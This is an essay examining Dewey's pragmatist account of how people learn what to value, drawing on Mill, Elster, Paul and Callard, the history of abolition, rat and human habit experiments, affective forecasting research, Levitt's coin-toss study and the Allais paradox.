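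Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, argues that Dewey struggled with the role of final ends for most of his career and never found a satisfactory answer, although one was available to him as a pragmatist. Richardson points out that Dewey's emphasis on particular situations does not by itself rule out general human goods, because the ends people adopt in those situations might all be ways of specifying such goods. On this reading, the walker who turns back at the ditch could be working out what a good day outdoors is for someone with poor balance.

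### Millgram on learning from experience what matters

The woman in the friendship example could do all her reasoning without any new experience. Elijah Millgram, in *Practical Induction*, argues that people also need experience to learn what matters to them, because their circumstances keep changing. He thinks they learn it by a kind of induction, which ordinarily means observing cases and drawing a general conclusion. In practical induction, the observations are pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A person uses them to judge particular cases, then generalises from these judgements to a view about what is worth caring about.

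Imagine a man who plays tennis to win. He wins several matches against weak opponents and goes home feeling flat each time. He also loses a few long, close matches and is happy for the rest of the day. He judges that the easy wins were worth little compared with the close defeats, and eventually he concludes that a hard game matters more to him than winning. He starts looking for stronger opponents. His experience gave him evidence for this change, although nobody argued him into it and he did not deduce it from anything he wanted before.

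A follower of Hume will say that the man always wanted pleasure and has merely found out which matches provide it. If so, practical induction is ordinary induction about the causes of pleasure, and his final end has not changed. Millgram can reply that pleasure is the man's evidence and not his goal, just as a thermometer reading is a doctor's evidence about a patient. The man now wants hard games, and might turn down a pill that gave him the same pleasure without the tennis. This seems a good reply, but it raises the question of what the pleasure is evidence of. A doctor can check a thermometer against other signs of fever, but it is less clear how the man could check whether his enjoyment showed that hard games matter or only that he enjoyed them.

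### Where does the questioning stop?

The objection about an endless chain still needs an answer. Hume's chain of questions stopped at a man's dislike of pain, and the walker's stops at her fear of injury, without which she would have gone on to the lake. Dewey accepts that deliberation has such stopping points. Anderson reports that he wrote that judgement eventually comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear". A person who took nothing for granted while deliberating would have nothing to guide her.

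Dewey denies only that the same things must be beyond question every time. Suppose the walker turns back at many ditches over the years. One day she notices that her friends have stopped inviting her, and she wonders whether she is too afraid of getting hurt. She is now using her love of walking and of company to appraise the fear she relied on before. If her knees get worse, she may have to ask whether walking is still worth the harm it does her. Similarly, a chemist trusts her scales while testing a powder and tests the scales on another day.

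Eames describes a related dilemma for Dewey. If all valuing is immediate, Dewey's theory becomes a form of subjectivity, but if all valuing depends on thought, it becomes a kind of idealism. The walker's case suggests how Dewey could avoid both. At any one time she values some things without examining them, but she can examine any of them later.

This stops the regress without a highest good, but it does not show that every prizing would change under examination. Hume's man could think about pain for a month and dislike it just as much afterwards. It also does not ensure that people who start from different prizings will come to agree. A cautious walker and a reckless one could each examine all their desires, judging each by the others, and still disagree about the log. Dewey would want them to act on their desires and compare the results, but they might also disagree about how much a broken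 leg matters compared with an afternoon at the lake.

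## How can a judgement of value be tested by acting on it?

Dewey wanted people who disagree, like the cautious walker and the reckless one, to act on their desires and compare the results. He could liken this to a scientific experiment because, according to Anderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave value judgements the form of a prediction, which Anderson roughly paraphrases as "try it, you'll like it". The prediction is that if someone does a certain thing, certain consequences will follow and people will value them.

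In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey distinguishes "satisfying" from "satisfactory". A man who says that his lunch was satisfying reports a fact about himself, and there is nothing to argue about. If he says that it was satisfactory, he is predicting that it "will do", and he may turn out to be wrong later. Dewey draws the same contrast between what people desire and what is desirable. Whether people ought to have a desire that passes the test is a further question. He calls a liking casual if the person doesn't know what produces it or what it leads to, and he would keep the word "value" for likings that people still approve of after looking into both.

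People can use past experience to decide what to try. Someone who has enjoyed three novels by the same writer, for example, has good reason to expect to enjoy a fourth. But Dewey thought that even well-tested judgements are provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows how the untried alternatives would have turned out.

### An accountant becomes a teacher

Suppose an accountant of forty is unhappy, blames this on the pointlessness of her work, and decides to teach mathematics. She expects that she will spend her days helping children understand it, that she will enjoy this, and that she will stop being unhappy. She could be wrong in at least three ways:

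- She retrains, but spends most of the day keeping order and filling in forms. Her causal prediction has failed. She still doesn't know whether she would enjoy explaining mathematics, because she hardly ever does it.
- She gets a quiet class who learn well, exactly as she expected, and finds it dull by half-term. Here she was right about the consequences and wrong about how much she would like them.
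- The class learns, she enjoys teaching, and she is still miserable every evening. She begins to suspect that her marriage was the trouble all along, in which case she misdescribed the problem. Anderson compares this to a doctor who reconsiders the diagnosis when the treatment fails.

She should respond differently in each case, by trying another school, looking for other work or talking to her husband. But she may find it hard to know which case she is in. If she dislikes her first year, she can blame the school or her own inexperience, and she could go on making such excuses for ten years. Scientists have a similar difficulty, since faulty equipment may have caused a bad result, but they can usually repeat the experiment with better equipment, whereas she has time for only a few careers.

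A good result can mislead her too. She may care little for teaching but make close friends in the staff room, so the move turns out well even though her reason for it was mistaken. And even if everything goes as she predicted, she learns that teaching is satisfactory but not whether it is better than moving to another accounting firm would have been.

### Mill's competent judges

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) had already proposed a test for comparisons of this kind. In *Utilitarianism*, he argues that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not out of a feeling of moral obligation. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is of higher quality.

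The accountant could use a version of this test by talking to people who have done both jobs. She would need to choose them carefully, because former accountants who hated teaching have gone back to accountancy, so those still teaching are the ones who liked it.

Mill faces a harder problem with people who know both poetry and drink and choose drink. He replies that the capacity for nobler pleasures is easily lost without use, so these people are no longer competent to judge. This is probably true of some of them. But the reply would allow Mill to disqualify anyone who disagrees with him, and a drinker could equally say that years of study have ruined the poet's capacity to enjoy drink. Mill needs some sign other than the choice of drink that a person has lost the capacity, such as being unable to follow a poem he once knew well.

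In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people should be free to carry out "experiments of living", because practice shows what different ways of life are worth. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser 2024) contrasts two later uses of this idea. Ryan Muldoon treats the experiments as collective efforts that drive social progress and help people discover why some of their existing arrangements work so well. Anderson (1991) is more interested in what an experiment can teach the person who lives through it, and her main example is Mill himself.

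### Mill's breakdown as evidence

James Mill brought up his son, John Stuart, on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, and by his late teens John Stuart had placed all his hopes of happiness in reforming the world. He writes in his *Autobiography* (1873) that in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and already in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at that instant. He realised that he would not. Since the end no longer attracted him, he could not see how he would ever care about the means.

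Mill traced what had gone wrong to his education. His teachers believed that people come to love or hate things because pleasant or painful ideas become attached to them, so they had used praise and blame to attach pleasure to the general good. Mill now thought that attachments made this way had something "artificial and casual" about them and could not survive the habit of analysis, which his father had also taught him. He was still convinced that sympathy with other people was one of the surest sources of happiness, but knowing this did not make him feel that sympathy.

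After some months, Mill read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy whose father has died promises to be everything to his family. Mill cried, and then slowly improved. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's shorter poems, which gave him a pleasure that he thought everyone could share and that would last even in a reformed world. He concluded that people become happy by aiming at something other than their own happiness, and that they need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellects.

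According to Schliesser, Anderson sees Mill's life as a valid test of a conception of the good, and thinks Bentham's conception failed it. She holds that such a conception should give people in crisis an understanding of themselves that they find compelling and that explains and resolves the crisis. Bentham's theories offered Mill no remedy. Mill's later view that some pleasures are higher than others could explain both his collapse and his recovery.

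Mill's collapse seems to be weak evidence against Bentham's values. He lost interest in reform, but also in his favourite books, music and his own reputation, and a depressed person may lose interest in nearly everything, whatever values they grew up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* connects the crisis with his intense studies and the weight of expectation on him, which would explain it even if nothing was wrong with Bentham's values.

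The recovery is somewhat better evidence, because Mill tried several remedies with different effects. Wordsworth's poems helped him, while Byron's did not. However, he was already recovering when he read Wordsworth in 1828, and he had found little in *The Excursion* a few years earlier. He also persuaded his friend Roebuck, another radical, to read Wordsworth, but Roebuck thought it was all flowers and butterflies.

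Mill says he never stopped believing that happiness is the goal of life. So by his own account, the experiment counted against a method of upbringing and a narrow view of where happiness comes from, but not against his most basic value.

### Britain's abolition of slavery

Anderson (2023) also applies the idea of an experiment in living to whole societies. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, she asks how people can tell that a change in their norms is progress without assuming that the new norms are better. She suggests that they look at how the change came about. If people changed their norms through learning, such as by correcting a bias or trying out a new arrangement, they have some reason to think the result is an improvement.

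Elizabeth Anderson distrusts attempts to settle questions of value by thought alone. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that people often regret important decisions they made carefully and with all the information they could get. She considers philosophers even less reliable when they imagine what they would do in a made-up case, because they have nothing at stake. Her example of bias is the French philosopher Condorcet, who held that women should have equal rights at once but was willing to let slaves wait decades for their freedom.

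Anderson's lecture on abolition, summarised in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, begins with John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace". Newton had captained a slave ship and had tortured and killed people he was transporting. He was very religious and had no scruples about any of this until much later, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. He almost certainly knew its consequences all along. Anderson's explanation is that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until other people contest it.

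Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in most British colonies in 1833. VAHS's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) describes how the government tried to ease the change for slaveholders by letting forced labour continue for some years as "apprenticeship", and how many abolitionists protested. Free labour replaced apprenticeship in 1838. People at the time already saw this as a trial. A writer in the Westminster Review in 1853 called it England's "great philanthropic experiment", and *Jubilee's Experiment* traces how abolitionists in the United States used the Caribbean colonies as propaganda in their own campaign.

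People disagreed about what the experiment was testing. Planters and many politicians wanted to know whether the sugar estates would prosper without slaves, and in Jamaica sugar production fell sharply. Many freed people wanted to work their own land and choose how to spend their time, so they could see the same fall as a sign that things were going well. Whether the experiment succeeded depended on whose description of the problem people accepted, whereas in the accountant's case only one person had to describe it.

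Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States and argues that freed people, by contesting the terms of their work, did much to shape what others understood freedom to mean and partly corrected others' racist beliefs about them. In each country they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued they should have.

This history is strong evidence against some of the factual claims made in defence of slavery. Slaveholders in the American South wrote that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, whereas free workers did not move south to become slaves. This is a good example of Mill's test, because the people who escaped had experienced both slavery and free labour, and very rarely chose to go back.

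It is less clear that the experiment showed slavery to be wrong. Even if every estate had gone bankrupt and everyone in Jamaica had become poorer, most people would still say that slavery had been wrong. Anderson can answer that economic output was never the proper test. In her view, the aim of moral inquiry is to find rules that everyone can accept living under, and slaves showed that they did not accept slavery every time they ran away or broke their tools. This seems right, but it means that her standard does not come from the experiment. A slaveholder who did not care what slaves could accept would have learned only that they disliked slavery, which he could have learned without the experiment.

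It is also unclear whether people changed their minds because they learned something. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, explains the timing of the British movement partly by the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown argues that abolition was not inevitable, because a lasting movement against slavery arose only once in history. Abolition could still have been a discovery, since people have made many scientific discoveries by luck. But with only one case, it is hard to separate the effect of learning from the effect of politics.

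After Reconstruction, a movement of white southerners took away many of the rights that freed people had won, and its members presumably thought that they too had learned from experience. Anderson reasonably answers that an experiment is more likely to correct people's biases when everyone it affects can help design and interpret it. The white southerners achieved their result by shutting black people out.

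### When the trial changes the person who judges it

After ten years of teaching, the accountant will judge teaching as a teacher. She may have come to care about children's progress and stopped caring about money, partly because she sees a lot of progress and earns little money. If she then says that she made the right choice, it is not obvious how strong her verdict is as evidence that she did.

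The philosopher Jon Elster discusses a simple case of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has shifted to fit the available options without the person noticing, because wanting what one cannot have is unpleasant. He distinguishes this from a deliberate decision to want less, which Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He thinks people who adapt without noticing usually belittle what they can't get, whereas people who change their desires on purpose learn to like what they have. If every school had rejected the accountant and she had then decided that teaching was a dreary job, her preference would be adaptive, like the fox's.

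Addiction raises a different difficulty, since a person who takes heroin because he expects to like it often does like it. Dewey would tell him to consider the wider consequences, and most addicts do come to regret them. But an addict might stop caring about everything the drug makes him lose, including his job, his health and his friends, and then he would not count these as losses.

Yet people acquire many harmless tastes in much the same way. Few children like coffee or olives the first time, and they come to like them by trying them repeatedly, often to please their friends. If people judged by the first taste alone, nobody would learn to like things they disliked at first. Dewey would trust the connoisseur, who has drunk coffee for years and can say what is good about it. But a long-time smoker can also say which brand she prefers and why, so this ability doesn't distinguish a harmless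 taste from a harmful one.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), makes the problem more general. Some experiences teach a person something that she could not have learned without having them, such as what a durian tastes like. Others also change what she most cares about. Having a first child often does both, so a woman who is deciding whether to have one cannot fully imagine what it will be like, and cannot assume that her present preferences will survive it. Here is an invented example of how she might value the two outcomes:

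| | By her present preferences | By her preferences as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Has no child | 8 | 2 |
| Has a child | 3 | 9 |

If she has no child, her preferences stay as they are and she is pleased with her decision. If she has one, she is equally sure she did the right thing. "Try it, you'll like it" is true of both options, so she can't use Dewey's test to choose between them. She can't just compare the 9 with the 8 either, because nothing guarantees that a point means the same before and after she has a child.

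Paul suggests that the woman ask whether she wants to find out what her new life and preferences would be like. One objection is that she could ask parents how it went, or read surveys of their happiness. Paul answers that averages may not apply to her, and that relying on them alone would leave her own point of view out of one of the biggest decisions of her life.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard objects that people rarely change their values all at once. She describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music, which still mostly bores her. The student promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end of a symphony, but she would be disappointed if, years later, she were still listening for the chocolate. Callard calls her present reasons "proleptic" because the student treats them as stand-ins for a better reason that she can't yet see. Because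 the student works at the change and knows that her understanding is incomplete, she is partly responsible for the person she becomes.

This seems to describe most learning better than a single leap does, and it separates the student from someone who drifts into using heroin. It separates him less clearly from a recruit to a cult, who also believes that his present understanding is poor and may work for years to see what the older members see. Callard could say that music has something of value for the student to grasp and the cult has nothing for the recruit. But the recruit joined the cult to find out whether it did, and by the time he decides, the cult will have shaped his judgement.

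### Learning or moulding?

We can try to tell whether someone has learned or merely been moulded by seeing whether her desire survives once she knows where it came from, but Mill's case counts against relying on this test. The fox might give up his low opinion of grapes if he understood why he had formed it. But when Mill examined the origins of his concern for other people, it disappeared, and few of us would conclude that concern for others is only the result of conditioning. Some of his concern came back later, although he knew as much about its origins as before. A smoker can also know exactly how advertisers and school friends got her started and want a cigarette just as much.

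Elster proposes checking whether the change in desire reverses. If the fox eats the grapes once someone lends him a ladder, he had only adapted to being unable to reach them. A woman who has lived in both the city and the country and learned that she prefers the city should still prefer it after she moves away. But addictions can also last for years after a person loses access to the drug, and people who have been poor all their lives may not want what they lacked even when they can finally have it. It helps if the person can go back, as the accountant can, because her staying is then some evidence for her judgement. A parent can't go back, but it would be odd to conclude that parents learn nothing from having children.

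Mill's test was to ask people who had experienced both alternatives which they preferred. This worked well for slavery, because almost everyone who had the choice moved from slavery to freedom. The test gives no answer in Paul's example of having children if parents and childless people each prefer their own lives. No mother of fifty knows what being fifty without children would have been like. With heroin, the test may give the wrong answer. Many people who have tried both heroin and sobriety go back to heroin, and anyone who dismisses them as incompetent judges must explain why this is fairer than Mill's treatment of the drinkers.

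The remaining option is to ask how the desire affects other people, whose preferences the trial has not changed in the same way. The addict may no longer mind losing his job, but his children do. Dewey would approve of this check, since he thought that before endorsing a desire we should ask whether an impartial observer could approve of someone who had it. But real observers are often not impartial. If a woman has learned to want nothing except to look after her husband and sons, they and the neighbours may be delighted with her. If her daughter goes to university and no longer wants that life, the whole family may think the daughter has changed for the worse.

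These checks fail in different cases, so it is worth using them together. Most people who have tried heroin might favour it, but the harm to addicts' children would count against it. The contented wife has her family's approval, but she might change her mind if she had her own money and somewhere else to live. Fugitive slaves' desire for freedom passes every check, because they knew why they wanted it, kept wanting it once they had it, rarely went back, and wronged nobody by leaving. Even together, the checks don't settle whether the woman should have a child. She may have missed some evidence, or neither life may be better for her until she has chosen one.

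## Do people come to want what they have found good?

Dewey's method assumes that people come to want something more after trying it and finding it good, and less after finding it bad. If so, the accountant who tries teaching and finds it dull should lose her wish to teach. Psychologists have been testing assumptions like this since at least the early 1980s, at first mostly on rats, and their results only partly support Dewey.

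A rat can't report what it wants, so experimenters teach it to press a lever for food or drink and later count how often it presses when the lever delivers nothing. Withholding the food or drink keeps the rat from learning anything new about them during the test, so the number of presses measures how much the rat was already inclined to work for them.

### What a rat has to taste for itself

In experiments published in 1992, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let some of them eat as much as they liked before the test. The full rats pressed less than hungry ones only if they had eaten the pellets on some earlier occasion when they were not hungry. Otherwise, they pressed just as often.

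In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) found the same pattern with thirst in 32 rats. For six days the rats alternated between thirsty days and days with plenty of water. Half of them tried a new flavoured drink only on thirsty days, and the other half only on days with water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group had free access to water and the rest stayed thirsty. The table gives average presses in the test as a percentage of average presses in the last training session.

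| | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| First tried the drink when thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| First tried the drink when not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

After drinking all the water they wanted, the rats that had only ever had the drink when thirsty worked for it as hard as before, at 107% of their training level. The rats that had already tried the drink when they were not thirsty worked at 40%. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, the first group also slowed down, to 77%.

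The rats might have lost interest in the whole box rather than in the drink. To check this, Lopez and colleagues trained another 36 rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tried only one of the drinks when it was not thirsty. After free access to water, the rats cut back on whichever action had earned them the drink they had tried when not thirsty, so they seem to have had a particular result in mind.

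Psychologists call this process incentive learning. It also works in the other direction. *Animal emotion* describes how Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food when they were not hungry, then deprived some of them of food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had previously eaten the same food while hungry. Similarly, rats that become ill after drinking sugar water keep working for it until they taste it again and find it unpleasant. The woman with the stomach ache could work out that ice cream was the cause and stop buying it, but a rat apparently has to taste the food again first.

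These results suggest Dewey was right that the body's needs alone don't determine what an animal will work for, and that the animal has to learn the value of a thing by trying it. But Hume's followers can say that the rats, like the tennis player, always wanted pleasure and only learned when this drink provides it. Both sides predict the same number of presses, so the experiments don't decide between them.

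Old attachments also seem to take more experience to undo. In later experiments, rats were trained for much longer while hungry, and eating some pellets when full then made no difference to how much they pressed the lever. This was because they had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed the lever so many times. When the experimenters let them eat more pellets while full, it again changed how much they pressed.

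But experience is not the only source of new wants. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes rats that had only ever found very salty water unpleasant. When they became short of salt for the first time, they immediately acted as if they knew it would now be satisfying. This looks like the opposite of Balleine's result, perhaps because the salt-deprived rats were reacting to a signal that salt water was coming, whereas Balleine's rats were acting to get food. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a change in bodily need directly affects an animal's learned reactions to signals, but affects its goal-directed actions only after it has consumed the food or drink in its new state. Dewey's "desires" are closer to goal-directed actions, while a sudden craving for salt is more like what he called an impulse.

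### When the action outlasts the desire

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test, called outcome devaluation, for whether an animal is still acting to get a result. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), the experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food less appealing to it, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it sick. After moderate training, the rat presses less than it would for food it still values, but after very long training it keeps pressing anyway.

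In other experiments, rats still adjusted after long training, so the number of repetitions cannot be the only factor. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats ignored the loss of value when rewards had become available every 15 seconds on average, but not when the interval was 90 seconds.

The usual explanation is that the overtrained rat no longer presses the lever to get food, because the sight of the lever is enough to set off the movement. If so, its desire for the food may have changed with experience, as Dewey would expect, while its behaviour stayed the same. This fits his view that habits run without the person attending to them. The explanation also implies that a person could find out that something is bad, stop wanting it, and carry on doing it for years.

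### Trying to give people habits

Long training has been much less effective in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first success, with 31 participants who pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits by long training:

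| Participants | What they worked for | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | avoiding an electric shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | avoiding a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | coins in a computer game | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | 1 day | 3 days |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 day | 3 days |

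In the shock experiment, participants pressed a left or right pedal to protect the wrist on that side. After the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist, participants pressed the pedal on that side 74% less and the other pedal 2% less, and the amount of training made no significant difference. The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In the one with corn chips, the three-day group pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900 times, yet both groups adjusted equally well when they were tired of a snack.

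De Wit and colleagues admit that the training may have been too short. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a habit, ranging from 18 to 254. Tricomi's participants also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to think about what they were doing.

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found that extra training made no difference. But most of their participants, however long they had trained, kept pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of. Both teams concluded that a single day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew that nobody would make them eat it right away, and they may have hoped to have it later.

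To remove this possibility, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. Their participants earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a cash payment, then learned that one of the two would cost them money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 clearly cut back on earning that item. Longer training went with more flexibility, as 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days cut back, compared with 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. The students who adjusted least also tended to show a smaller gap in how much they liked the two items, and the same kind of link appears in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams.

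These links are fairly weak (correlations of 0.32 in the new experiment and 0.20 and 0.28 in the older data), so lingering desire probably explains only some of the pressing. A message in capital letters that gold now loses you money is also a good reason to stop and think. The students may have formed a weak habit and overridden it. Dewey would expect this, since he held that people start to think about what they are doing when a habit runs into trouble.

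Habits show up more readily when people have less chance to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on an old response when they had to answer very fast, but gave the right one when they had more time. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained on a phone app in their everyday lives. Those who trained for longer became less sensitive to a loss of value, but the most engaged users tended to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a game that produces inflexible responses in about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants in one version and 30% in another. They have not yet shown that the game is related to habits in daily life.

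In a field experiment closer to daily life, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate. Presumably they could taste that it was stale in both places. This supports Dewey's advice to the drinker to change his routine rather than think harder about the goal.

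### Predicting what one will like

Dewey's nurse can rely on her imagined life in the capital only if her reactions to it now resemble her reactions to living it later. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) distinguishes three kinds of utility that economists had often treated as one. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, experienced utility is how good the outcome is when it comes, and predicted utility is how good the person expects it to be.

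In one study, participants predicted how their liking for something such as ice cream or plain yoghurt would change if they had it every day for about a week, and then they did so. Some came to like it more and others less, but the change each person predicted had little or no relation to the actual change. Rozin (2009), in *Time management*, says that he and Karlene Hanko got the same result with two new foods and two new body products. He presents it as an exception to his general belief that people learn from experience.

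This supports Dewey's view that people have to try things, but also complicates it. If tastes change over a week of eating yoghurt, the first spoonful is a poor test of whether someone will like it, and the first week may be too. The accountant may need years in the classroom before her liking for it settles, and Dewey's theory gives her no way to know when it has.

A person's present state can also distort their predictions of what they will want. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), people chose between fruit and junk food to receive a week later, and their hunger at the time affected what they picked. Someone who rehearses next week's lunch in imagination, as Dewey recommends, does so with today's appetite. The rats that had only had the drink when thirsty made a similar mistake.

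Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued that people make the more general error of overestimating how strongly and for how long future events will affect them. In many studies people have misjudged how they would feel after breaking up with a partner, moving house, losing an election or missing a promotion. Gilbert and Wilson think one reason is that people underestimate their ability to recover from misfortune.

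Linda Levine and colleagues replied in 2012 that part of this apparent error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a researcher asks a voter how she will feel if her candidate loses. She takes this to mean how she will feel about the loss, and says "terrible". After the election the researcher asks a different question, how she is feeling in general, and she says "fine" because she is thinking about other things. Levine's team found that people predicted their feelings about an election result and an exam grade quite accurately when both questions were about the event itself. Wilson and Gilbert answered that this confusion could not explain all the results, and the two sides have not settled how large the error is.

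Everyone in this dispute agrees that foresight is of some use. People know, for example, that they will feel bad if they lose their jobs. But someone deciding what to want usually needs to know how her life as a whole will go, and even Levine's participants got this wrong. The nurse may correctly predict that she will miss her mother whenever she thinks of her, but misjudge how many of her days in the capital this will spoil.

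Gilbert and Wilson's explanation raises a further problem for Dewey. If people recover from disappointments partly by finding new ways to see them, as the fox did when he decided the grapes were sour, then their later satisfaction is not very good evidence that things turned out well. Ownership has a similar effect. Economists have given some people an object and asked how much money they would take for it, and have asked others to choose between the same object and various sums. Both groups can go home with either the object or the cash, but those who already have the object require significantly more money to go without it. Having the object makes them value it more, although they don't seem to have learned anything about it.

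### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain produces wanting and liking in partly separate ways, so a person can want something intensely without enjoying it much. By "wanting" he means a pull towards a thing, which need not involve any plan or judgement. His view casts doubt on the earlier suggestion that people want things because they expect to like them, even if they often expect wrongly.

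Some of the evidence comes from 1960s experiments described in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Researchers placed electrodes in the brains of rats, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus, and the rats worked eagerly to switch on the current. When the researchers switched it on for them, the rats suddenly began to eat, drink or have sex. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes also pressed a button to stimulate themselves, and had sudden urges to drink or have sex when the current was on. Researchers at first assumed that the electrodes gave intense pleasure. Berridge thinks they may have given rather little pleasure and mainly made the rats and patients want things.

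If this is right, a person may learn that something is disappointing and still feel as drawn to it as ever. Many people with addictions say this happens to them. Addiction is a more serious difficulty for Dewey than the overtrained rats, because the rats may only have been acting from habit, whereas an addict may feel a strong desire in the ordinary sense of the word. Even if the craving is not a desire in Dewey's narrower sense, it counts against his hope that appraising a thing changes how much people prize it, because addicts may have appraised the drug correctly many times without the craving weakening.

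Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus is a very unusual cause of wanting, and these experiments do not show how often wanting and liking differ in people without electrodes or addictions. For most foods and most people, wanting and liking probably match closely enough for Dewey's purposes.

### Letting a coin decide

The effects of big decisions are hard to study because people who leave their jobs, for example, differ from people who stay. Those who leave may be happier afterwards because they were more confident or had better offers, rather than because they left. The economist Steven Levitt got round this problem by asking people to let a coin decide. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), he used his website to invite people to take part if they could not make up their minds about a major decision, such as divorce, or a minor one, such as changing their hair colour.

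Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, reports an experiment in which a virtual coin toss determined whether people were told to make a change they were considering or to leave things as they were. They were free to ignore the result. For important decisions, people told to change were more likely to do so. Six months later they were, on average, happier and more satisfied with their decisions than people told to leave things as they were.

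An invented example shows why it helps to compare people by what the coin told them rather than by what they did. Suppose the coin tells 1,000 people to change and 550 do, and tells another 1,000 to stay as they are and 450 of them change anyway. The coin has then altered the decisions of about 10% of people. If the first group is 0.2 points happier on average on a ten-point scale, and the coin could affect happiness only by altering decisions, then the average gain for each person whose decision it altered is:

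0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 points

Chance alone put people in one group or the other, so differences in confidence or job offers should roughly cancel out.

*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) explains that, under the usual theory of choice, people who cannot decide should be choosing between options that are about equally good for them, so on average it should not matter which they take. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious, and advises anyone who cannot decide to choose the change.

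For Dewey, this is some evidence that deliberation can leave people with too low an opinion of a life they have not tried. These people had presumably thought about their decisions a good deal before they turned to a coin, and many would have done better to act sooner. But they were an unusual group, since they were undecided, came across Levitt's invitation, and were willing to let a coin influence them. Someone who was sure she wanted to stay married had no reason to take part, so Levitt's advice does not apply to her. His further remark that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting" goes well beyond what he found.

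The study also measured happiness and satisfaction, not whether people came to want their new lives for their own sake. Six months is a short time to judge a divorce. Some of the extra happiness may also come from no longer having to decide, since someone who resigns has usually settled the matter, while someone who stays can keep wondering whether to leave. Happiness from that relief is little evidence of whether the old job was worth wanting.

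## Do people change their preferences when they reflect?

Levitt's participants found out what a change was like by living with it. Dewey also expected people to revise their desires by thinking, before they do anything they can't undo. Some economists have tested this by showing people their own choices between gambles and letting them choose again. Other researchers have taught students about the consequences of eating meat and then checked what they bought for lunch.

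### Savage corrects himself

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage, who had built a theory of rational choice on a few basic principles, to choose between some imaginary gambles. His choices violated one of these principles, the sure-thing principle. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe how Savage then convinced himself that he had made an error.

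An invented example with smaller sums shows what the principle requires. Someone draws one of a hundred lottery tickets at random and has to choose twice between a safe gamble and a risky one.

| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| First choice, risky | £0 | £30 | £20 |
| Second choice, safe | £20 | £20 | £0 |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £30 | £0 |

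The sure-thing principle rules out a tempting combination, which is to play safe in the first choice, where £20 is certain, and take the risk in the second, where she will probably win nothing anyway. Within each choice, tickets 26–100 pay the same whichever gamble she picks, so they give her no reason to prefer either. Tickets 1–25 offer the same options in both choices.

The same result follows from expected utility. If *u*(*x*) is the value she places on winning £*x*, she should play safe in the first choice when

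*u*(20) > 0.05*u*(0) + 0.20*u*(30) + 0.75*u*(20)

and in the second when

0.25*u*(20) + 0.75*u*(0) > 0.80*u*(0) + 0.20*u*(30)

Both reduce to 0.25*u*(20) > 0.05*u*(0) + 0.20*u*(30), so she should play safe both times or take the risk both times.

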